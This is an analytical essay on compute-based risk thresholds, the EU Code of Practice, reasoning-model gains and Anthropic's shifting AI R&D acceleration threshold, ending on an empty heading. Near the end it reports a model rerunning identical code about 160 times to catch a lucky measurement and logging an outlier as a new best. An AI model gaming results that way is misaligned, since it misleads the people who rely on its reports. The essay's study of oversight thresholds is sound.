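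Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and in 2024 they recommended that US authorities review their threshold at least every couple of months. They also described thresholds that adjust automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model to date. Such a threshold would keep too many ordinary models from exceeding it, but it would miss even more of the small, capable ones, because it would rise while the compute needed to train them fell.

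### Trigger points in the EU's Code of Practice

A provider above the 10²⁵ line also needs to know when to test, which the Act leaves to the Code of Practice. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The earlier *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) assumed there would be few models with systemic risk and warned that the Code might have to change significantly if their number grew considerably.

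The final Code has no equivalent of the twofold, fourfold or sixfold rules. Providers who sign it commit to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. The Code suggests defining these by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or its tools and permissions. Effective compute is not among these examples, but a provider could presumably still use it.

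A provider that chose training compute alone would miss improvements in methods, as a fixed compute threshold does, though on a smaller scale. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes 353 days. If methods improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows almost 23-fold over the same period. It is therefore important that the Code also requires a full assessment before any model goes on the market, whatever its compute. For the most capable models already on the market, providers must update their reports at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

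The Code addresses forecast errors more directly than the companies' early policies did. Each provider sorts risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's (2025) framework document has the same elements, including trigger points for light and full tests, safety margins, and estimates of when models may reach higher tiers.

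Providers must also include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for how accurate similar past assessments have been. The Code doesn't set the margin's size. A provider could use the sixfold figure from the early policies but would have to justify it. The calculation of the missed trigger suggests that sixfold is too small for a provider that tests at fourfold intervals and may be wrong about efficiency.

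Some of the information providers must report would help the AI Office keep its own estimates current. This includes new designs that materially improve computational efficiency and scaling laws that point to new ways of improving models. In principle, the Office could learn about a jump in efficiency before it appeared in public benchmark results.

### Intervals, expiry dates and recalibration

A forecaster should give a range of dates as well as a central one, because a single date leaves out most of what the forecaster knows about the error. In the illustrative case, compute grows 4.2-fold a year, and the threshold is 17 months away if efficiency improves sixfold a year. The full range around that efficiency estimate runs from no gain to 50-fold a year, which puts the threshold anywhere from 3.2 years to 10 months away. The forecaster should also state the assumed rate of compute growth,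 since that could be wrong too.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* projects that by October 2028, the best models will handle tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Someone planning safeguards would need to prepare for quite different systems at the two ends of that interval. The interval also doesn't account for a change in the trend, which the paper treats as a separate risk.

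Which part of the range to use depends on the decision. A company deciding when to have safeguards ready should use the early end, because being ready too late is worse than being ready too soon. A government estimating how much a rule will cost industry might reasonably use the middle.

A forecast used in a safety argument also needs an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without new evidence. One way to set the date is to ask how soon effective compute could outgrow the buffer at the fastest rate the developer takes seriously:

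expiry in years = ln(buffer) / ln(g at the fast end)

For a sixfold buffer, this gives 203 days if the fastest plausible efficiency gain is sixfold a year and 122 days if it is 50-fold. The developer should then subtract the time it needs to test and put safeguards in place. If that takes 60 days, it has to start by day 143 in the first case and day 62 in the second.

Some events should end a forecast's validity early. Under the Code, providers should list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk, and update their reports if one occurs. For a forecast based on effective compute, these could include a new training method, a model that scores well above the trend, or evidence that a benchmark has faulty questions.

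The developer can also correct its estimate of the growth rate with each new model. In the example of the missed trigger, it expected a fourfold increase in effective compute by day 205. Suppose it then measures the model's performance and finds that effective compute has grown 6.1-fold. Solving for the growth rate gives about 25-fold a year, and dividing by the 4.2-fold growth in compute gives an efficiency gain of sixfold. The threshold that seemed almost 16 months away is now about 10 months away.

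One reading isn't enough to establish the rate of efficiency gain. If this reading could be 20% too high or too low, the implied gain could be anywhere from 4.3-fold to 8.3-fold a year. The developer should combine it with earlier readings and be wary of announcing an acceleration based on one good model, given how often the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* produced false alarms in simulations. But the developer can shorten the next testing interval immediately, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed one. It should also keep its old forecasts and record how far off each one was. After several models, it could use those errors to check whether its stated intervals had been wide enough.

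## Reasoning models and the gains that pre-training compute misses

A developer that corrects its efficiency estimate with every new model can still miss a large gain if it measures only pre-training. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in AI models has come from reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training and from letting models use more compute when they answer. Either can bring a model closer to a capability threshold without increasing its pre-training effective compute.

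### What tools, prompts and fine-tuning were worth in 2023

Pre-training compute missed some gains in capability even before reasoning models. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after training and converted their benefits into compute-equivalent gains. On the tests they helped with, most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

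| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times as high |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a fine-tuned copy of the model pick the best | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times as high |
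| Software that lets a model try out its code and revise it | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 times as high |

The first row describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. It beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but showed no significant gain in translation.

Davidson and colleagues compared published scores rather than running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. When they checked chain-of-thought prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains. For some techniques, they couldn't calculate a gain. For example, a language model on its own can't run a chemistry experiment on laboratory equipment, so there is no baseline curve for measuring the gain of a model that can.

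The low cost matters for safety because it lets many more people improve a model. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Some enhancements needed less than 0.01% of the original training compute, which for GPT-4 would cost under $5,000. They therefore suggested a safety buffer.

### o1 and the start of reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI used RL to make that reasoning more productive. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's performance improved steadily with more RL and with more time to think. The table compares o1, mostly at its longest thinking time, with the earlier GPT-4o.

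| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (a mathematics exam for strong school students) | 12% | 74% | 3.0 |
| GPQA diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 51% | 77% | 1.2 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88% | 91% | 0.3 |

Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rose by one unit for every tenfold increase in compute on all three tests. Then o1's effective compute would be about 2 times GPT-4o's measured by MMLU, 16 times measured by GPQA, and more than 1,000 times measured by AIME. But scores rise faster with compute on some tests than on others, so an analyst needs a separate curve of score against compute for each test.

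Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted such curves to OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1. Other tests and pairs of models gave broadly similar results, with a central estimate of about tenfold. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they came from.

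These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI sometimes had to guess which model a reasoning model came from, and its curves left out other improvements in training methods. About 10% of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no gain. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, probably because a computer can check the answers and so provide a clear reward during training.

### Why the pre-training figure hardly moves

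Suppose a developer tracks effective compute by a model's performance during pre-training, as Anthropic planned to do in its second policy. The measurement is final when pre-training ends, so it stays the same even if the developer then uses 5% more compute on RL and the model's score on a difficult exam rises from 12% to 74%. Anthropic's separate count of post-training progress, in months, wouldn't show how large the gain was. Measuring loss again after RL wouldn't help much either, because this kind of RL rewards a model for reaching correct answers, not for predicting ordinary text.

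More computation at the time of use, known as inference compute, doesn't change any training figure. But it can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded, for instance because its program passes a test. If it can make 100 independent attempts, its chance of solving the problem is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with small language models that play chess. They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already favoured. On hard puzzles, it could also lead the models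 to correct moves they had almost never chosen before.

If RL only made abilities more reliable, testers could find most of them by giving a model many attempts before RL. In the chess experiments, RL greatly improved the models' success on a single attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Repeated attempts before RL would therefore have given some warning of what the models could do afterward, though they could have missed the rare moves on the hardest puzzles.

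### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training.

Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result with only $20 million of pre-training, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million.

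OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments and more high-quality post-training data than OpenAI could manage in time. OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model, partly because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding.

The exact compute figures are uncertain, and the comparison covers only each model's final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. There is also no agreed way to count the compute behind a larger model that generates training data for a smaller one.

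Epoch AI says GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 20 points lower than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, these suggest a large gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, but the comparison is rough because the index measures general ability and You was talking only about coding.

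tmychow extended a trend from Meta's Llama 3 models in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for its pre-training compute. More pre-training still improved models, but reasoning training improved them for much less money.

Suppose GPT-5 used half as much training compute as GPT-4.5, but its reasoning training improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Its effective compute, estimated from performance, would be five times GPT-4.5's, so a rule requiring a test after each fourfold increase would apply. A developer that only counted operations would count half as many as for GPT-4.5 and conclude that no test was due. OpenAI had dropped its twofold rule in April 2025, about four months before it released GPT-5.

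### Adding reinforcement learning to the count

The simplest fix is to add RL compute to the total, but RL has often been too small a part of the total for this to help. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's RL compute for its R1-Zero model was 3.75% of its pre-training compute. From that starting point, a tenfold increase in RL compute would raise the total by only a third, and an 84-fold increase would only quadruple it. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold in one generation, from o1 to its successor, o3.

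A better approach is to give RL its own scaling curve. Khatri and colleagues used

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the share of problems a model solves, R₀ is that share at the start of RL, and C is RL compute. A is the ceiling that the model approaches as C grows, M is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B at 1 and M at 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The model scores 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and almost 60% after a million. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds three, so RL compute doesn't convert into training compute at a constant rate.

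Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. But the curve's ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. With the old arithmetic, no amount of RL would have brought the model to 55%. A model that scores 55% therefore has no finite effective compute relative to that baseline, and a fourfold increase is undefined.

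These predictions also applied to new problems from the same mathematics dataset the model had trained on. A developer worried about hacking would need to know how far the gains carry over to hacking. Khatri and colleagues largely left such questions open, although they found that scores on a separate mathematics exam also rose.

The value of RL also depends on the pre-trained model. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could use the pre-training loss to predict performance after a given amount of RL, and models that had trained on more games improved faster. As the total compute budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for one small model. A full measure would therefore have to be a function of pre-training and RL together. Estimating one for a leading model would be difficult, because short RL runs don't show the level at which performance will plateau.

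Developers would also have to agree on which compute to count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the compute used to generate attempts, score them and learn from them. A developer that left out scoring could report a much smaller figure if the scorer is a large model. No standard exists yet, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that there are few studies of RL scaling laws.

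### Fixing the inference budget

A developer can estimate effective compute from the finished model's test scores instead of counting RL compute. This estimate includes the benefit of RL on the skills tested, but it depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. Giving successive models the same token limit makes their results comparable.

The token limit can also hide progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. It allowed 10 million tokens per attempt on FrontierMath, compared with a typical limit of 1 million, and 5 million instead of 64,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Models could also submit many answers, and in some tests they were told whether each one was correct.

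Scores on several benchmarks, including those for cybersecurity, kept rising as budgets grew well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually gained more from the larger budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate ability more with each generation. Suppose an old model scores 40% with a small budget and 45% with a large one, while a new model scores 42% and 70%. A developer that uses only the small budget will see almost no change and may skip the full round of tests.

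McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability as a curve over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same points. This is the most convincing fix for safety testing because it shows what attackers could do with a little money and with a lot. But it costs more, and it gives several estimates of effective compute, while a fourfold rule needs one. The safest choice would be to let the largest increase anywhere on the curve trigger the test.

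Giving every task the same token budget also makes long tasks look harder than short ones. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, separates the extra compute a model needs because a task is larger from extra spending relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. A tester could apply this distinction by setting each task's budget at, say, a tenth of what a person would cost.

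### Converting inference into training compute

The third fix is to convert between the different kinds of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord cites two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times as much training compute. He also derives a rate for RL from OpenAI's charts. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the same multiple of RL compute gave about half the gain, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

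Together, these rates imply that inference has to grow by the power of 1.5 of a training increase, and RL by its cube.

| Increase in training compute | Equivalent increase in inference | Equivalent increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 6-fold | 15-fold | 216-fold |
| 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of this exchange rate. Turning on extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text, which should be equivalent to about 5 to 7 times as much training compute. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the tenfold gain from reasoning, on a logarithmic scale, to longer thinking, which is a factor of about 3. The exchange rate is therefore roughly right but overestimates the gain by a factor of about two in this case.

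The conversion is much less accurate for tests that hardly benefit from reasoning, such as GeoBench, where models guess the location of a photo. The rate also varies by model, since models need RL to make good use of a longer chain of thought. The conversion is accurate enough for deciding how large a safety buffer should be, but not for a fourfold trigger.

### How long the gains can last

Ord argues that developers have nearly exhausted the gains that RL can deliver for little extra compute. RL started from a very small base, so scaling it up added little to the total at first. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In November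 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two from RL beyond GPT-5. He thought that most progress from reasoning after that would require longer thinking, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses a model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that RL helps largely by making longer thinking productive. But it calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because OpenAI's charts contain few points and originally had no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also make RL more efficient. Khatri and colleagues' method improved scores more than twice as steeply as a common alternative, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

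Epoch AI also expects the cost of longer thinking to fall quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

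The two sides also disagree about AI agents. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether models can do longer tasks only because people spend more on each one. Redwood Research found that the longest tasks leading models could do had not become more expensive relative to human work. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the longest tasks the models could do doubled in length about every three months.

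Ord is right that RL can't keep growing tenfold every few months at little extra cost. His conclusion that progress will soon slow is weaker, because it assumes that RL stays about as inefficient as it was for o1 and o3. METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster after October 2025 without faster growth in training compute. This fits better with Epoch AI's view, although it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from RL. Forecasters shouldn't assume that the first burst of gains from reasoning will repeat every year, but they also shouldn't rule out another one.

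### An inability claim without new pre-training

The tenfold gain from early reasoning models is larger than the sixfold buffers that Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned. A model that had narrowly passed a warning test at a sixth of the dangerous level could have crossed that level after reasoning training, with less than 20% more compute and no new pre-training. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of post-training progress.

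Someone can also use up the buffer by giving the model more inference compute, without training it further. By Ord's estimate, 15 times as much inference compute is equivalent to six times as much training compute. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 78 times the usual inference budget on Humanity's Last Exam. If a developer tests a model only with the usual budget, its claim that the model lacks a capability may not hold against an attacker who is willing to wait longer and pay more.

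The developer therefore has to state which version of the model the claim covers, which tools the model has and how much inference it may use. For example, it might claim that a model can't complete a particular attack when given a web browser and 10 million tokens. The developer needs to test again before it applies more RL, adds a tool or raises the token limit, even if the underlying pre-trained model is a year old.

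A claim that an attack would be too expensive also goes out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's most aggressive case, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Much of that drop comes from newer models, but cheaper chips and more efficient software also make the original model cheaper to run.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit fine-tuning and the length of each session, though a customer may get around the session limit by saving the model's notes and starting again. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't enforce these limits or withdraw the model when someone finds a better technique. Any claim it makes about the model's capabilities then has to allow in advance for improvements that outsiders could make for a few thousand dollars.

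## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic used effective compute in its fourfold rule to decide when to test a model. It also used the measure to define the level of danger from AI systems that speed up AI research. The company worried that such systems could bring unpredictable advances faster than it could evaluate them. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research and development (R&D) in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic required, at a minimum, security that would protect the model's weights from theft by a hostile state.

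### Two years of progress in one

Under the policy of May 2025, a model would count as having reached AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected a certain growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. In one year, it would have to grow as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the growth in an average year as

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

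The first number is the yearly growth in compute used to train leading models, the second is Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the third is the gain from post-training enhancements, which Anthropic called an informal estimate. Over two years, a 35-fold yearly increase compounds to 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000.

Rounding to 1,000-fold lowers the threshold by only about three weeks of average progress, since a 1,000-fold increase takes 1.94 years at 35-fold a year. The inputs are a bigger concern. The compute figure covers 2018 to May 2024, Ho and colleagues' estimate covers 2012 to 2023, and Anthropic gave no source for the post-training figure. Multiplying the three also assumes that the gains don't overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements measured one at a time delivered much less in combination.

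The numerical test also did not account for the cause of an acceleration. Epoch AI credited early reasoning models with about a tenfold gain. If post-training multiplied effective compute by 10 in one year instead of by 3, total growth that year would be 118-fold, equal to 16 months of average progress. Human researchers could produce a jump like that without help from AI.

### How far the figure can move

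The table shows what happens to the threshold when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed input | Growth in an average year | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35-fold | 1,200-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency 1.8-fold a year | 23-fold | 520-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency 5.3-fold a year | 67-fold | 4,400-fold |
| Post-training 2-fold a year | 24-fold | 550-fold |
| Post-training 5-fold a year | 59-fold | 3,500-fold |

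The 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold rates are roughly the ends of the interval Ho and colleagues first published. With their later, wider interval, the threshold could be anywhere from about 340-fold to 650,000-fold.

The range is so wide because Anthropic squares the yearly figure. If c, a and p are the yearly gains from compute, algorithms and post-training, and T is the threshold, then

log T = 2 × (log c + log a + log p)

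Any error in log a produces an error twice as large in the log of the threshold. If the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low by a factor of 1.5, the threshold is too low by a factor of 2.25.

Some of this error cancels if Anthropic makes the same mistake when it measures later growth. If efficiency really improved fourfold a year between 2018 and 2024, two years of progress would multiply effective compute by about 2,500, and a threshold of 1,200 would be half as high as it should be. But if Anthropic also understates later efficiency gains by the same factor, effective compute will actually have grown about 1,800-fold by the time the company measures 1,200. The threshold would then be too low by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

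An error in the scaling curve can cancel out if the analyst compares two rates measured in the same way. If a faulty curve overstates all growth in log effective compute by 30%, it overstates the old and new pace by the same proportion, so their ratio is still correct. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its fixed multiple with a comparison of rates.

### Three new definitions in 2026

Anthropic changed the definition three times between February and July.

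| Version | In effect from | What counts as dramatic acceleration | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | The leading model's effective compute grows about 1,000-fold in a year | Average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Overall capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | Pace expected without significant help from AI |
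| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1 | That expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI |

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic kept the idea of two years of progress in one year but removed the 1,000-fold figure and the calculation behind it. It also broadened the concern to any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For the time being, it would still assess only AI research, where it expected AI to be strongest.

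Readers pointed out that "two years in one" could mean either that AI doubles the progress of models or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the progress of models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the difference with an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean about 81-fold growth in a year, since 9 × 9 = 81.

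The 81 is an illustration and doesn't replace the old figure of 1,000. At the 35-fold pace of the 2025 policy, 81-fold growth is only about 15 months of progress. But the example shows that doubling progress is demanding, because AI researchers can invent better methods but can't quickly build more chips. If compute kept growing threefold, methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or 3 × 3 × 3, by improving three times as fast as usual. With the 2025 figures, algorithms and post-training together would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

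Version 3.1 also added a second way to cross the threshold. A model would do so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but the new comparison is harder to make than one with the pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024, which can be estimated at least roughly. The new comparison depends on how fast AI would have progressed in 2026 if it had not helped with the research, and nobody can observe that.

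Anthropic revised the comparison again in version 3.4 to address a case that version 3.1 seemed to cover. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research, and by 14 points a year during its fastest sustained period. AI now does a great deal of the research, and the index rises by 13 points a year. Without AI, it would rise by only 6, because the easy improvements have run out. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the twofold test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the index would have to rise by at least 28 points a year, twice its fastest sustained rate.

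Anthropic defined a sustained period as at least three model generations. It reasoned that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. That's sensible if the threshold is meant to detect a runaway feedback loop, as Anthropic said it was. But it means a company could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the acceleration threshold. In the same changelog, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

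The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. In 2025, Anthropic required itself to have security against states before it trained or deployed a model at this level. Since version 3.0 of its policy, it has recommended such security to the whole industry, while it plans to run ambitious security research projects itself and to log and analyse all critical work on AI development. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy. Anthropic must then have an outside party review its Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information. Its commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead applies only once it has a highly capable model or is about to have one.

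### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model already scored too high on most of the automated tests for the results to rule this out.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which didn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance. Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave other answers to clarify what they had meant, which METR thought could push answers towards lower risk. One of the five never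 answered the question directly.

METR agreed, partly because of its tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important scientific field.

METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out dramatic acceleration. Progress could become much faster if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of research. METR suggested tracking indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending. Algorithmic efficiency is the part of effective compute that Anthropic had taken from Ho and colleagues in 2025 and then removed from the definition.

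### The slope of a capability index

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to measure the overall pace of its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculated the index from the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new record on the index. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, starting the later period at a different model each time, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with one starting point and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another.

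*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If so, doubling the index's yearly rise is equivalent to squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Anthropic could therefore look for a doubling without first deciding whether effective compute normally grew 23-fold, 35-fold or 67-fold a year.

The results depend heavily on where the later period starts, because one very good model can dominate the average pace over a short period. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a later statement by Anthropic that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or five months ahead of the trend. An extra 5.8 points at the end of an eight-month period raises the average pace to 1.6 times the trend, while the same gain at the end of a two-month period raises it to 3.6 times.

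Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the model's score. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index uncertain. The company checked that the ratio was fairly stable when it left out families of benchmarks or groups of models. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release to see whether every new model had seemed like a break in the trend at the time. But it had few record-setting models, and the similar method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was prone to false alarms.

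### Why Anthropic did not count the acceleration

A ratio of 1.86 is close to the twofold line, and 4.3 is well above it. Anthropic still concluded, with moderately less confidence than before, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Its main reason was everyday experience with the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior staff.

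In one of the failures described in the system card, the model had finished making a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments. In most of them it reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded an outlier as a new best. In a survey of 18 employees, however, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

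Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing the steeper slope to AI:

- It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had made the advances without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflected work done with earlier models, so it couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up research.
- Greater productivity doesn't translate fully into faster progress, partly because researchers need compute to test their ideas.
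- Several early claims that the model had made major research contributions turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but the public can't check them because Anthropic kept the details secret, though it shared more with outside reviewers. The second reason is correct, but it also means the index can show an AI-driven acceleration only after it has begun. To get any warning, Anthropic has to forecast what a new model will contribute to the next one.

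The argument about productivity depends on a number that Anthropic did not publish. Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times as large.

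Suppose the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. If a 40-fold increase in productivity doubles the rate of progress, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold increase makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. With a power of 0.5, a fourfold increase would double the rate. Anthropic is surely right that the power is below 1, but its conclusion depends on how far below 1 the power is.

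It is also unclear what the employees meant by fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. A real gain of that size would move the post's forecasts of when AI will transform research much earlier.

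The employees may have meant something weaker. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half on meetings, reading and planning. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% of the original time, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive overall. Someone thinking mainly about coding might report a much higher figure. METR already doubted, based on its own experiments with software developers, that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

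Anthropic also reasoned that if the index showed no acceleration in overall progress, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not causing one. But this doesn't follow if progress from other sources is slowing down, a case Anthropic had to address three months later in version 3.4. A steady slope can show that the threshold as Anthropic now defines it hasn't yet been crossed, but it is a poor measure of how much of the research AI is doing.

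### Later models

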